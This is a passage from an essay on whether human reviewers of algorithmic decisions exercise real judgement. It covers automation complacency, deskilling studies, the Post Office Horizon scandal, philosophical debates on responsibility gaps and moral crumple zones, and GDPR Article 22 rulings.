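Raghavan has since argued, with the philosopher Brian Hedden, in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) that critics exaggerate the danger. They point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people will end up without one whether firms share an algorithm or not. They also suggest that discrimination may be easier to detect under monoculture, because everyone's results follow directly from one ranking. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) reaches a similarly reassuring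 conclusion about overall welfare in its own model of hiring.

The point about detection seems right in principle, but somebody has to be able to examine the ranking across employers. The pymetrics researchers could do this because the company gave them its data under an agreement that let them publish freely, which no single employer could have done. Hedden and Raghavan themselves accept that a single algorithm explores less, since it tends to favour familiar types of candidate over less familiar ones. That makes the problem of missing outcomes worse, whereas if a hundred lenders use different software, some will lend to seasonal workers and find out that they repay.

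### Why reliable systems are harder to supervise

In her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that the more advanced an automated system is, the more crucial the human operator's contribution may be. If a computer makes the decisions because people aren't good enough at making them, it is hard to see how a person could tell which ones to accept. Bainbridge also noted that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a screen where very little happens.

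Zerilli and colleagues apply this argument to machine learning. They use the term *control problem* for the tendency of human supervisors to become complacent, over-reliant or too diffident when a system is reliable. If software is wrong once in 1,000 cases and a reviewer handles 100 a day, an error will come up about every two working weeks. Nearly all of the reviewer's experience suggests that checking is pointless, and the reviewer would be almost justified in concluding that the system needs no supervision. According to the research they cite, the problem affects experts as much as novices, and training does little to correct it.

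This kind of complacency requires a system that is very reliable but still fails often enough to matter. People stay alert when a tool fails often, and some studies have found that operators detect more failures when automation is less reliable. At the other extreme, a car's automatic gearbox fails so rarely that a complacent driver risks almost nothing. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that organisations should generally keep decision tools out of high-stakes decisions unless the tools are significantly better than people in the relevant domain or subdomain. They think weaker tools can sometimes be useful if they draw on information that a person couldn't process alone, but the danger of complacency gradually returns as such tools improve.

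The word "subdomain" matters here because the housing software is right 96% of the time overall but only 60% of the time about the small group. The association would learn this only if somebody noticed the errors in that group, and complacent reviewers are unlikely to. The advice to rely on better-than-human systems is sound, but it assumes that an organisation has some other way of finding out where a system is worse than a human.

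The control problem doesn't affect every reviewer. The radiologists who kept overriding a tool that was better than most of them were not complacent. Much of the research Zerilli and colleagues draw on comes from aviation, shipping, driving and industrial plants, where the operator mainly watches and waits. A reviewer who has to form a view of each case before acting has more to do than such an operator, but one who approves a list of 400 cases in two hours probably doesn't.

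### Does deferring erode skill?

Bainbridge also argued that supervisors lose the abilities they need to supervise. Physical skills deteriorate without use. Knowledge of how to handle a process develops only through practice and feedback, which classroom teaching can't replace. An experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may therefore be out of practice by the time the system fails.

If this happened to the housing reviewers, so that they recognised 30% of wrong recommendations instead of 60%, their flag rate in the small group would drop from 27% to 15%, even if they judged every case as conscientiously as before.

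Some of the most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI. They compared those from the three months before the centres introduced AI with those from the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that the share of examinations in which doctors found an adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The review calls this an early signal, because the study wasn't randomised and the patient mix or season could have differed between the two periods.

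A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They recorded how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
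|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only significant change was that the inexperienced doctors improved while they had the AI. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found that these doctors performed about as well afterwards as they had at the start. Six of the 13 doctors got worse between the first phase and the last, five got better, and two stayed the same.

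Pedersen and colleagues attribute the contrast to timing. The Polish doctors were using AI in some examinations during the same months in which they performed the unaided ones, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Doctors may look around less when they expect software to point things out, and recover the habit once they stop using it. An eye-tracking study cited in the trial found that doctors' eyes travel a shorter distance when AI is on. If so, the Polish doctors had lost a habit of attention more than a skill. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegian doctors may never have relied much on the AI, since they found no more polyps with it than without it.

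AI may even help people learn. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared the later, independent work of six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI did better. With so few doctors, the result could easily be due to individual differences between them.

There is no good evidence yet that using AI in colonoscopy causes a lasting loss of skill. But doctors using this kind of AI still steer the camera, watch the screen and remove the polyps, so they get a lot of practice. Bainbridge's argument is about people who have stopped doing the task. A manager who approves evictions without opening the files resembles Bainbridge's operators much more closely than the endoscopists do, and we can't learn from the colonoscopy studies what happens to such a manager's judgement over several years.

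### The Post Office Horizon case

The British Post Office began introducing the Horizon accounting system in its branches in 1999. Horizon reported how much money a branch should have but made no recommendations. When software faults made that figure too high, the sub-postmaster who ran the branch appeared to have lost or stolen the difference. The Post Office demanded the money and prosecuted hundreds of people. According to The Independent, the wrongful convictions took place between 1999 and 2015. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025), a summary of the official inquiry's first findings, describes people who were held responsible for small sums and others who went to prison.

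The housing reviewers raised no flags because they didn't read the files. In the Horizon case, sub-postmasters kept reporting that the figures were wrong, but many have recalled the Post Office's helpline telling them that nobody else was having the problem. A single unexplained shortfall is weak evidence of a computer fault, since carelessness or dishonesty can also cause one, but hundreds of shortfalls among people with no history of dishonesty are strong evidence. Each sub-postmaster knew about only one branch, so only someone who put the complaints together could see the pattern. In 2025 the Post Office's chair, Nigel Railton, admitted that it "did not listen to postmasters".

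The courts made the pattern harder to establish. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer record to show that the computer was working properly, until Parliament repealed the rule in 1999. Since then, courts in England and Wales have presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains.

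A defendant can rebut the presumption that software worked correctly by pointing to a fault. But the best evidence of a fault in Horizon was that the same problem kept occurring in other branches, and the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, held those records. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on AI in criminal justice, told the ministry that sub-postmasters had been unable to rebut the presumption. People could then treat each conviction as further evidence that the software was sound, much as they can treat a reviewer's acceptance of a recommendation as proof that it was right.

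The ministry asked for evidence about the legal presumption on computer evidence in January 2025, but the presumption was still in force in March 2026. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that members of the House of Lords then proposed an amendment that would have required prosecutors to offer a reasonable demonstration that their software was reliable. In a later debate on the same bill, also on Parallel Parliament, one peer regretted that the law would leave "the absurdity" in place. GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence* reports that a minister, Lord Stockwood, said work was under way to bring the matter to its "logical conclusion".

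The first volume of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's report covers the human impact and compensation. According to the inquiry, its chair, Sir Wyn Williams, decided to publish the remaining volumes together. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* reported in 2026 that those volumes were highly unlikely to reach Parliament before that September.

### Can audits find the errors instead?

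Reviewing cases one at a time is arguably a poor way to find systematic errors. A central record of unexplained shortfalls would probably have exposed Horizon sooner than more sceptical prosecutors in individual cases would have. This could be a reason for organisations to let reviewers defer, or remove them, and rely on statistical audits.

The pymetrics study is good evidence for audits. American regulators generally look for possible discrimination when a group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the highest group's rate and the difference is statistically significant. Bommasani and colleagues found that 10.6% of positions failed this test for Black applicants, and that about 26% of applications from Black applicants went to those positions. A recruiter reading one application could not have noticed this pattern, however independent their judgement.

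The study also shows how an audit can miss a fault. The company's researchers had previously analyzed applications for all positions together and found no difference large enough to prompt scrutiny. Across all positions, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90, above four fifths. The disparities appeared only when the study examined each position separately.

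Audits can also be much more efficient than routine review. Suppose experts thoroughly examine 500 of the housing association's 10,000 cases, chosen at random, without seeing the software's recommendations. They would find about 20 errors, ten of them among the roughly 25 tenants from the small group. The reviewers who judge one case in ten would produce 72 flags from all 10,000 cases, of which only 24 would be real errors. An organisation that wants to know where its software fails would learn more from the experts.

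But this audit only reduces the need for human judgement, because people must still judge 500 cases properly. Comparing the software with past decisions would avoid that effort, but those decisions may contain the same errors. An audit can also rely on the assumption that caused the problem, as when the Ombudsman investigated Robodebt and judged the debts accurate on the information the department held.

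Auditors also have to decide which groups to compare, and they can look only at differences that somebody has recorded. Even race was missing for about 60% of the applicants in the pymetrics data. The association's database may have no field for "council pays late", and software that searches for unusual clusters can't find one defined by a fact that nobody entered. An officer who phones Dana learns that this category exists and matters, and an audit can then count the other tenants in it.

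Audits can also come too late. A year-end audit might show that 40% of the recommendations about Dana's group were wrong, but by then she would have been to court. A reviewer who reads her file can stop the case in time, even if her circumstances are unique and there is no pattern to find.

People can also defer to an audit as uncritically as to a recommendation. Zerilli and colleagues cite an AI Now Institute report about a risk-assessment system that Washington, D.C. introduced in 2004. The system was used for 14 years before anyone successfully challenged it in court, and the report attributes the delay to a long-held assumption that someone had already validated it rigorously.

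## Who is responsible when the person who signed did not judge?

Dana has already been to court by the time an audit finds the fault in the housing association's program, and she may well ask who is responsible. The manager who approved her case never opened it. The director who gave the manager two hours for 400 cases had never heard of Dana. The data team had agreed only to predict arrears, and it predicted hers correctly. Philosophers have argued for more than twenty years about whether harm can happen this way without anyone being to blame.

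### The responsibility gap

The debate started with machines that act without a person's approval. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) uses the term for cases in which a machine does harm and nobody meets the conditions for being responsible for it. He begins with the principle that we can fairly hold people responsible only for what they control, which requires that they know the relevant facts and can choose between alternatives.

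With an ordinary machine, we can usually tell from the manual who had control. If the machine did what the manual describes, the operator is responsible, and if it didn't, the manufacturer is. This no longer works for a machine that keeps learning after somebody buys it, because neither party can predict what it will do. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. We can't expect the engineers to have prevented this, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors.

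*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applies a similar argument to war. Suppose an aircraft controlled by AI deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Its programmers may have warned the army that this could happen, and the more the aircraft learns for itself, the less they can predict or control. The officer who sent it accepted some risk, as an officer does with long-range artillery. But if the aircraft chooses its own targets, we would be punishing her for choices she didn't control. Nor can we hold the aircraft responsible, because punishment only makes sense for something that can suffer. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control but aren't mature enough to be responsible. He thinks a war can be just only if someone can be responsible for each death, and concludes that using these weapons would be unethical.

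One reply is that the officer controls whether the aircraft flies, and therefore whether anyone in the area is at risk, even though she can't determine whom it will attack. Someone who drops bricks from a motorway bridge can't control which car they hit, but we still hold that person responsible. The officer has better intentions, so she may not deserve blame, but we can still ask her why she took the risk.

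Königs (2022) argues in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* that a gap could arise only where everybody took due care. If an engineer sends out a self-driving vehicle without trying to anticipate its risks, and it injures bystanders, she is negligent however unpredictable the vehicle was. She is even more clearly to blame if she knew the risk was high and went ahead, or if she wanted to hurt someone. Königs challenges those who believe in gaps to describe conduct that would be blameworthy if an ordinary machine did the damage, but blameless if an autonomous one did.

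Königs also argues that gaps wouldn't be much of a problem if they existed. Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, answers that a responsibility gap nobody minds makes as little sense as a calamity that bothers no one. They disagree partly about what “gap” means. Königs says that if we define a gap as a *problematic* absence of responsibility, his claim is simply that there are no gaps. Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, also denies that a gap arises, arguing that our practices of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to cope with technology.

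Another way to close the gap is to blame the machine. In *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024) compare a human taxi driver with a self-driving taxi. Travis, the driver, cares only about profit. He runs over a man lying in a dark lane because stopping would take time and nobody will find out. Tesber, the self-driving taxi, has the goal of maximising profit and does the same thing based on the same calculation. We think Travis is ruthless because he is indifferent to what is right. Altehenger and colleagues analyse this indifference as the lack of a certain desire, and argue that Tesber lacks that desire too. Tesber would then be blameworthy in the sense of attributability. They don't claim that it deserves punishment or owes anyone a justification.

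### What changes when a person signs?

Matthias and Sparrow both considered having a person approve each decision. One of Matthias's examples is software that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas with no senior pathologist. In a footnote, he says the "trivial solution" is to have an expert verify every diagnosis and assume responsibility for it. He rejects this only because the software is meant for places without experts. A city hospital that asks its pathologists to sign each diagnosis has adopted the trivial solution. Sparrow likewise accepts that human approval of every attack would avoid his dilemma for a while, though he expects armies to abandon it as combat gets faster.

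Both also describe how the problem can return. Matthias says that nobody can supervise a machine that has an informational advantage over its operator. Sparrow imagines a fighter pilot whose display uses AI to mark nearby aircraft as friend or foe. The pilot makes the final decision, but Sparrow doubts whether we can still hold the pilot responsible for firing if a mark is wrong. The display is decision support, and the same difficulty arises whenever a person has to act on information they can't test, even if the machine doesn't learn during use or pick its own targets.

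So requiring a signature mostly resolves the worry about control but not the worry about knowledge. The housing manager had complete control over Dana's notice, since it couldn't go out without her approval, but she knew nothing about Dana.

Königs's argument applies fully here, because someone who approves cases without reading them is an obvious candidate for negligence. But by his definition, a responsibility gap exists only if nobody is responsible because the system is autonomous, and the association's program does little more than sort accounts. If nobody is responsible for what happened to Dana, it is because so many people each contributed a little. Philosophers call this the *problem of many hands*, and Königs sets it aside because it also arises without autonomous machines.

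The argument for blaming AI is the least helpful. A program that estimates the probability of arrears is much less like an agent than Tesber is. Even if we could call the program callous, the people who built it, bought it and signed the decision would be just as much to blame, and Dana would still have no explanation or apology.

### When is the reviewer's ignorance her own fault?

Ignorance usually excuses people, but not if they are to blame for being ignorant. In "Culpable Ignorance" (1983), the philosopher Holly Smith describes a doctor who gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its eyes. He doesn't know that the treatment is dangerous, but he would have known if he had read his medical journals. Philosophers call this kind of explanation *tracing*, because we trace the blame for a harmful act back to an earlier choice. Tracing requires that the earlier choice was wrong,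 that it led to the ignorance, and that the person could have foreseen this kind of harm. (The tracing condition in the theory of meaningful human control is a different idea.)

Suppose the housing manager had two weeks for her 400 cases and decided on the first Monday not to open any. When she approves the list, she doesn't know that Dana's case is a mistake. But she knew on Monday that files sometimes contain good reasons not to sue, and she chose not to look. We can trace her ignorance to that choice and blame her for the result because she didn't judge the case. She still isn't the author of the decision, since she made no judgement about Dana.

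We can't trace a harm to a failure to check if checking was impossible. In the original story the manager has two hours, and even the most diligent manager would almost certainly have missed Dana's case in that time, so we can't say that Dana suffered because this manager didn't check. We might trace the harm to a different choice. After her first month the manager knew that she was approving hundreds of cases unread, and she could have complained or refused to sign. Keeping quiet is a different fault from being careless with Dana's file, and how much we should blame her for it depends on whether anyone would have listened and what she would have risked.

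Tracing also fails if checking would not have revealed the mistake. If nobody recorded that the council was late with Dana's rent, the manager could have read the whole file and still approved the claim. Sparrow's pilot has the same problem if he has no other way to identify an aircraft.

The ignorance may also not trace back to any earlier choice that we can blame the person for. The philosopher Manuel Vargas raised this objection with the example of Jeff, who is cruel when he has to lay off his staff. Jeff chose to become a jerk as a teenager because he thought it would make him popular, and he couldn't have foreseen that he would later have to dismiss employees. Reviewers often acquire their habits with even less thought. The radiologists who gradually stopped reading the scans that software marked as clear may never have decided to stop. We could still blame them for not noticing that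 they had stopped, but that is harder to justify if the software was right nearly every time and nobody told them about the exceptions.

### The director, the association and the developer

The housing director can't plead ignorance in the same way, because anyone can work out that nobody can read 400 files in two hours. The director may answer that the board wouldn't pay for more staff. That would be a good reason to take fewer cases to court, but not to collect signatures from someone who had no time to read the files.

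The association as a whole is responsible for things that no single employee chose, including what the program predicts, the threshold and the default. Nobody considered whether these were good standards for deciding whose homes to put at risk, so the association wasn't their author in any strong sense. But it had the power to examine them and a duty to its tenants to do so. An institution can be to blame for failing to judge, just as a manager can.

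Blaming only the association can be a way of blaming nobody. Its board members approved the project and could have asked how officers would spot tenants whose benefits were late. Some of the blame belongs to them as individuals, in proportion to what each knew and could have changed.

Sparrow thinks that developers who disclose a system's limits pass responsibility to those who decide to use it anyway. This is right if the users can act on the disclosure. If the data team had told the director that its program couldn't distinguish late benefits from unpaid rent, the director would have had to act. A warning on page 90 of a manual wouldn't pass responsibility to officers who have 18 seconds per case. If the team never looked for such weaknesses, it resembles Königs's negligent engineer.

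Developers are also responsible for the trade-offs they build in. The designers of the cancer software Matthias discusses accepted more false alarms to make missed cancers very unlikely. Matthias thinks nobody can justly blame the programmer for a particular false alarm, since nobody could have done better. But the designers still decided how many healthy people it was acceptable to frighten. They couldn't predict which patients would get a false alarm, but they can explain to any of those patients why they chose that balance.

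### Moral crumple zones and agency laundering

In practice, blame may not go to the people who deserve it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term *moral crumple zone* for cases where the human nearest to an automated system takes the blame for its failure, despite having had little control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Here, the human absorbs the blame, which protects the system's reputation and the people behind it.

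One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots reacted wrongly to a situation they didn't understand. But automation had left pilots with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, and then returned control to them when the sensors failed. Blaming the crash only on pilot error leaves out the people who designed that arrangement.

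Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham use the term *agency laundering* for cases in which a person or institution distances itself from a morally suspect action by attributing it to an algorithm. As with money laundering, the purpose or effect is to hide where something came from. Using an algorithm isn't laundering in itself. A hospital can openly adopt a policy of relying on software for routine scans and defend that policy when patients complain. It would be laundering its agency if it told them only that "the system" had found their scans clear.

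In an article for The Conversation, Latsis and a co-author (2020) warned that organisations may adopt AI "precisely in order to insulate themselves from blame". Bureaucracies have long let officials shift responsibility to rules and superiors. Latsis and the co-author argue that with AI, even the people at the top can do this, because they can say that a system recommended the policy.

Suppose a journalist asks the housing association about Dana, and its spokesperson answers, "Our software identified the account as high-risk, and a manager approved the action." Both statements are true. But citing the software launders the association's choices, because "high-risk" sounds like a discovery about Dana when it depends on what the association decided to predict. Citing the manager makes her a crumple zone, because it implies that she considered the case. The answer draws the journalist's attention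 to a program that can't be blamed and an employee who had 18 seconds to review the case, and away from whoever set the threshold and the workload.

The spokesperson may believe every word, so crumple zones and laundering are hard to prevent by appealing to people's honesty. An institution might also value a reviewer who does nothing to improve its decisions, because she can still take the blame for the errors she misses.

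### A traceable decision may have nobody who can answer for it

Heilbrunn (2026), in *Algorithmic governance and the diffusion of responsibility*, argues that recording who did what isn't a sufficient remedy, because *auditability* and accountability differ. A decision is auditable if we can reconstruct how it was made and verify that everyone followed the procedure. Accountability, in Heilbrunn's sense, requires someone who can justify the decision and answer for its consequences. This combines what earlier sections called answerability and accountability.

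In Heilbrunn's main example, an AI-assisted process rejects an applicant. Data scientists designed the model, HR specialists selected the variables, an outside firm supplied the infrastructure, recruiters interpreted the recommendation, a manager approved it and a compliance officer checked the procedure. Each can explain their own contribution, but none can explain why this applicant wasn't good enough. In another example, a manager rates an employee as underperforming because a dashboard recommended it. When the employee objects, the manager cites the indicators and gives no judgement of her own.

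The distinction is useful, but Heilbrunn also claims that accountability shrinks as traceability expands. The paper is a discussion draft and offers no measurements to support this. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from the American defence institute DKI APCSS, takes the opposite view. It points out that human decisions under stress have always been opaque, and that AI systems can create detailed records of the information considered and the options rejected. Such a record gives others the evidence they need to hold a commander to account, rather than excusing the commander.

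Dana's case suggests that each is right about something different. A good log would contain the threshold, the name of whoever set it, and a record that the manager approved 400 cases with one click. This would be excellent evidence for deciding whom to blame, and it would make the spokesperson's answer much harder to defend. But if nobody had a reason for taking Dana to court, the log could not supply one, and at best investigators could use it to establish that nobody had one.

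### Whom do people blame, and when do they feel responsible?

Elish's idea is partly a claim about how people assign blame, which psychologists can test. *In the loop, out of sync*, presented in 2026, reports experiments in which 780 people read about a hospital where an AI system wrongly gave a patient low priority and the patient died. They rated how responsible the system, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the board that commissioned it each were.

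The first experiment had 260 participants and varied the nurse's role. Participants rated her almost the same whether the system needed her authorisation for each decision or she could merely intervene. Their ratings were very different only when she was out of the loop altogether, with a gap of more than 1.39 standard deviations, which psychologists consider very large. People apparently care much more about whether a human was present than about what that human had to do.

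In the second experiment, with 520 participants, some read about a system that violated Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions for meaningful human control. These participants held the IT staff and the board more responsible than the others did, although the effect was modest (about 2% to 3% of the variation in ratings). But they held the nurse no less responsible. This fits the idea of a crumple zone well. It also suggests that people don't treat responsibility as a fixed amount, where blaming the board more means blaming the nurse less.

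Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, found that people do make allowances for a reviewer with a smaller role. They gave each of 300 adults one of three stories about a legal decision that turned out badly because somebody had given mitigating facts too little weight. Participants rated the human reviewer and the AI from 1 to 7, and also rated how far the decision reflected the reviewer's own judgement:

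| What the AI did | Reviewer's own judgement | Reviewer responsible | AI responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searched and organised documents | 5.66 | 5.56 | 1.99 |
| Recommended a decision that the reviewer could inspect and change | 4.70 | 4.44 | 3.22 |
| Did most of the analysis, with the reviewer checking for obvious procedural errors | 3.88 | 3.87 | 4.76 |

Participants held the reviewer less responsible when the decision seemed less her own, which is roughly how responsibility should be assigned under a theory of authorship. But the stories varied several things at once, including what the AI did, how much authority the reviewer had and how easily she could intervene, so we can't tell which of them mattered. Liu and Li also asked only about the reviewer and the AI. In the third story, participants rated the AI as more responsible than the human, but they could not blame the court or ministry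 that had designed the process. An institution that wanted to launder its agency would benefit if people assigned responsibility this way.

Other experiments measure how responsible people feel for their own decisions. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten 40-second videos. Each time the drone got into trouble, participants had up to seven seconds to pick one of six actions or reject them all. Some participants could select all six, while for others an AI had greyed out the actions it classified as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. In the last video every action led to a crash, so that everyone had experienced a failure before rating their responsibility.

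Participants who could select only one action felt less responsible than everyone else, and felt that they had known less and had less influence on the crash. People with two, four and six options did not differ significantly. Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without weakening people's sense of responsibility, provided that a meaningful choice remains. However, the only design that improved people's decisions, the single option, also made them feel less responsible. Participants rejected every action in fewer than 2% of decisions overall (about 3% in the single-option group), which suggests that being free to do nothing didn't seem like much of a choice.

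In the last video, nobody could have saved the drone, yet people with several options still felt more responsible than those with one. This was understandable, since they didn't know that every action would fail. More worryingly, it means a designer could make reviewers feel responsible for results they can't affect just by giving them more options. Faas and colleagues warn against such pseudo-choices and against using overseers as scapegoats.

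People may also feel responsible without acting on it. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* summarises research on what influences whether drivers take back control of a self-driving car. The more they trusted the car, the less likely they were to stay aware of their surroundings. Overall, they said they accepted responsibility, but their sense of agency had no significant effect on whether they intended to retake control in an emergency. The research measured stated intentions, not actual driving. Still, an employer shouldn't assume that a reviewer who signs a statement accepting responsibility will read the files more carefully.

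### How should we divide the blame?

It is better to assign blame by starting from the choices people made or neglected to make. We can ask whether each person could have foreseen this kind of harm and how hard it would have been for them to prevent it. If we went by how close people were to the final click instead, the housing manager would come first. Nor would it help to blame only the people who decided to sue Dana, because nobody made that decision.

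By this standard, the director and the board deserve most of the blame for what happened to Dana. They could have foreseen that a reviewer with 18 seconds per case would miss tenants like her, and they could have changed the workload, the threshold or the default. The data team deserves some blame for not testing how its program treated late benefits. The manager deserves some for keeping quiet, but much less than she would deserve if she had had two weeks and spent them on something else.

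Shares of blame needn't add up to 100%. If we discover that the data team hid a known fault, we should blame the team more but the director no less, because the director's decision about the workload was as bad as before. Compensation is different. If Dana lost £3,000, the association and its insurers have to agree on how to split that sum, and if one party pays more, another pays less.

Sometimes everyone will have taken reasonable care. Suppose the association tested its program on tenants with late benefits and gave reviewers enough time, but the council had wrongly recorded that Dana's claim had ended, through an error no reasonable check would have caught. Perhaps nobody deserves blame for that. We could call this a responsibility gap, but it would be no more mysterious than any other accident.

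Dana would still be entitled to an answer. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, supports this with the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous of the driver to dismiss the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him. Kiener argues that the driver owes the family an account of what happened, because he caused a kind of harm that all drivers have a duty to guard against. This is *strict* answerability, which doesn't require fault. Shoemaker disagrees, since the accident doesn't reflect the driver's judgement, but it would be strange to tell the parents they had no right to ask the driver anything.

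Kiener concludes that AI leads to an abundance of responsible people, not a gap, because so many people both contribute to a harm and have a duty to guard against it. For Dana, this could be almost as frustrating as a gap. If the manager, the director and the data team all owe her an answer, each may leave it to the others. An institution should therefore name one person to give the answer, with access to everyone else's records, while the others remain just as answerable.

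### Can someone take responsibility afterwards?

Chief executives often say "I take full responsibility" after a scandal they had little to do with. Kiener's earlier *Can we bridge AI’s responsibility gap at will?* examines whether saying this can make a person responsible for harm that an AI system caused. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose a similar "blank check" responsibility for weapons, in which a person of sufficiently high standing would accept responsibility for whatever the machines do. This at least avoids Sparrow's worry about treating officers unfairly, because the person has agreed to it. It is also the reverse of a crumple zone, since the blame falls on a powerful volunteer rather than on whoever was nearest.

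A person can take on some kinds of responsibility but not others. A new chief executive of the housing association can accept the consequences, for example by compensating Dana or resigning. But she can't become guilty of setting a workload she first heard about last week, just as an innocent person doesn't become guilty by confessing. If her resignation ended the inquiry, it would protect the people who were at fault.

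She can make herself answerable by finding out what happened and explaining it to Dana. An honest explanation might be that nobody had a reason to take Dana to court, because nobody looked at her case. This doesn't justify the decision, but Dana would probably learn more from it than from the spokesperson.

No one can become the author of the original decision afterwards, because authorship requires that someone's judgement affected it at the time. But the chief executive can read Dana's file and make a new decision. She will presumably withdraw the claim. If she instead upholds it for reasons she is willing to defend, the decision to *continue* is hers. She may just look for arguments to support what the association has already done, so it matters whether she would have withdrawn the claim if those arguments had turned out to be bad.

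People can also become authors in this way without meaning to. At first, Robodebt's officials could say that software had calculated each debt and that they hadn't known the calculation was wrong. But officials who knew that tribunals had repeatedly rejected income averaging, and who chose to keep demanding the money, can't blame the software for that choice.

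## Does the law's demand for a human decision-maker secure real judgement?

If Dana took her case to a lawyer, one of the first things the lawyer would check is whether a person had decided to sue her. In Europe, people have stronger rights against decisions made by software alone than against decisions a person makes with software's help. An organisation can therefore reduce its obligations by adding a person to the process, and courts and regulators have to work out whether that person decided anything.

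Lawmakers and judges can't tell from approval rates alone whether a reviewer has exercised real judgement, so they have tried several other tests. We can compare these tests by asking whether a reviewer who accepts everything without judging it could pass them.

### Article 22 and the word "solely"

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone a loan or a job would normally have such an effect. The right does not apply if the automated decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point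 of view and contest the decision.

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If any human act were enough to take a decision outside that category, an employer could escape the article by paying somebody to click "reject". The EU's data protection authorities tried to prevent this in guidelines they finalised in 2018. Under the guidelines, human oversight must be meaningful rather than token. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies the software's output without any influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated.

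The housing manager would fail this test because, although she had the authority to stop any of the 400 cases, she didn't consider the data in most of them. The pathologists who examined an image and then adopted a wrong prediction would pass, since they had authority, competence and the evidence in front of them. A recruiter who read every application but always followed the ranking, because she trusted it more than herself, would also pass. The guidelines exclude reviewers who don't examine the evidence, but they are much harder to use against reviewers who defer to the algorithm after examining it.

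A better test of "actual influence" is whether the reviewer exercised judgement and whether a different judgement would have changed the result. A stricter reading could exclude reviewers who never change a result, but a careful reviewer of an excellent system might also go months without changing anything. A regulator can check whether a different judgement would have changed the result by looking at the reviewer's powers, but usually has to infer whether the reviewer exercised judgement from things like workload and records.

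### When the score is the decision

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, and it gave only a general outline, citing trade secrecy. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

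The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, nobody would have had to explain the refusal properly, because SCHUFA could have said that it hadn't decided anything, and the lender couldn't have explained a calculation it had never seen.

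*Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024), a literature review for the French data protection regulator, summarises the ruling as finding that the bank employees' intervention was not meaningful because they systematically relied on the score. That is close to the ruling's practical effect, but the court's reasoning was different. It held that the decision was made at the credit agency, so it didn't need to decide how carefully anyone at the bank had worked.

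This makes SCHUFA unusually hard to satisfy by rubber-stamping, because a loan officer who accepts every score gives the applicant stronger evidence that the score was the decision. The same reasoning might apply to a company that scores job applicants for many employers, if those employers draw strongly on its scores.

The court didn't define "draws strongly", and an officer's agreement with the score doesn't prove reliance on it, since loan officers might reach the same conclusion independently from an applicant's bank statements. The ruling also doesn't require an officer to think harder. The officer can continue to accept the score if it falls under one of Article 22's exceptions and the agency provides the safeguards.

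### Uber's drivers

The courts in Amsterdam did examine what the human reviewers had done. Several drivers sued Uber after it deactivated their accounts for suspected fraud. Uber replied that employees in its risk team had investigated, and in 2021 the district court accepted that the decisions weren't solely automated. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed. Uber hadn't shown what qualifications and knowledge the employees had, and the court concluded that their involvement was not much more than symbolic.

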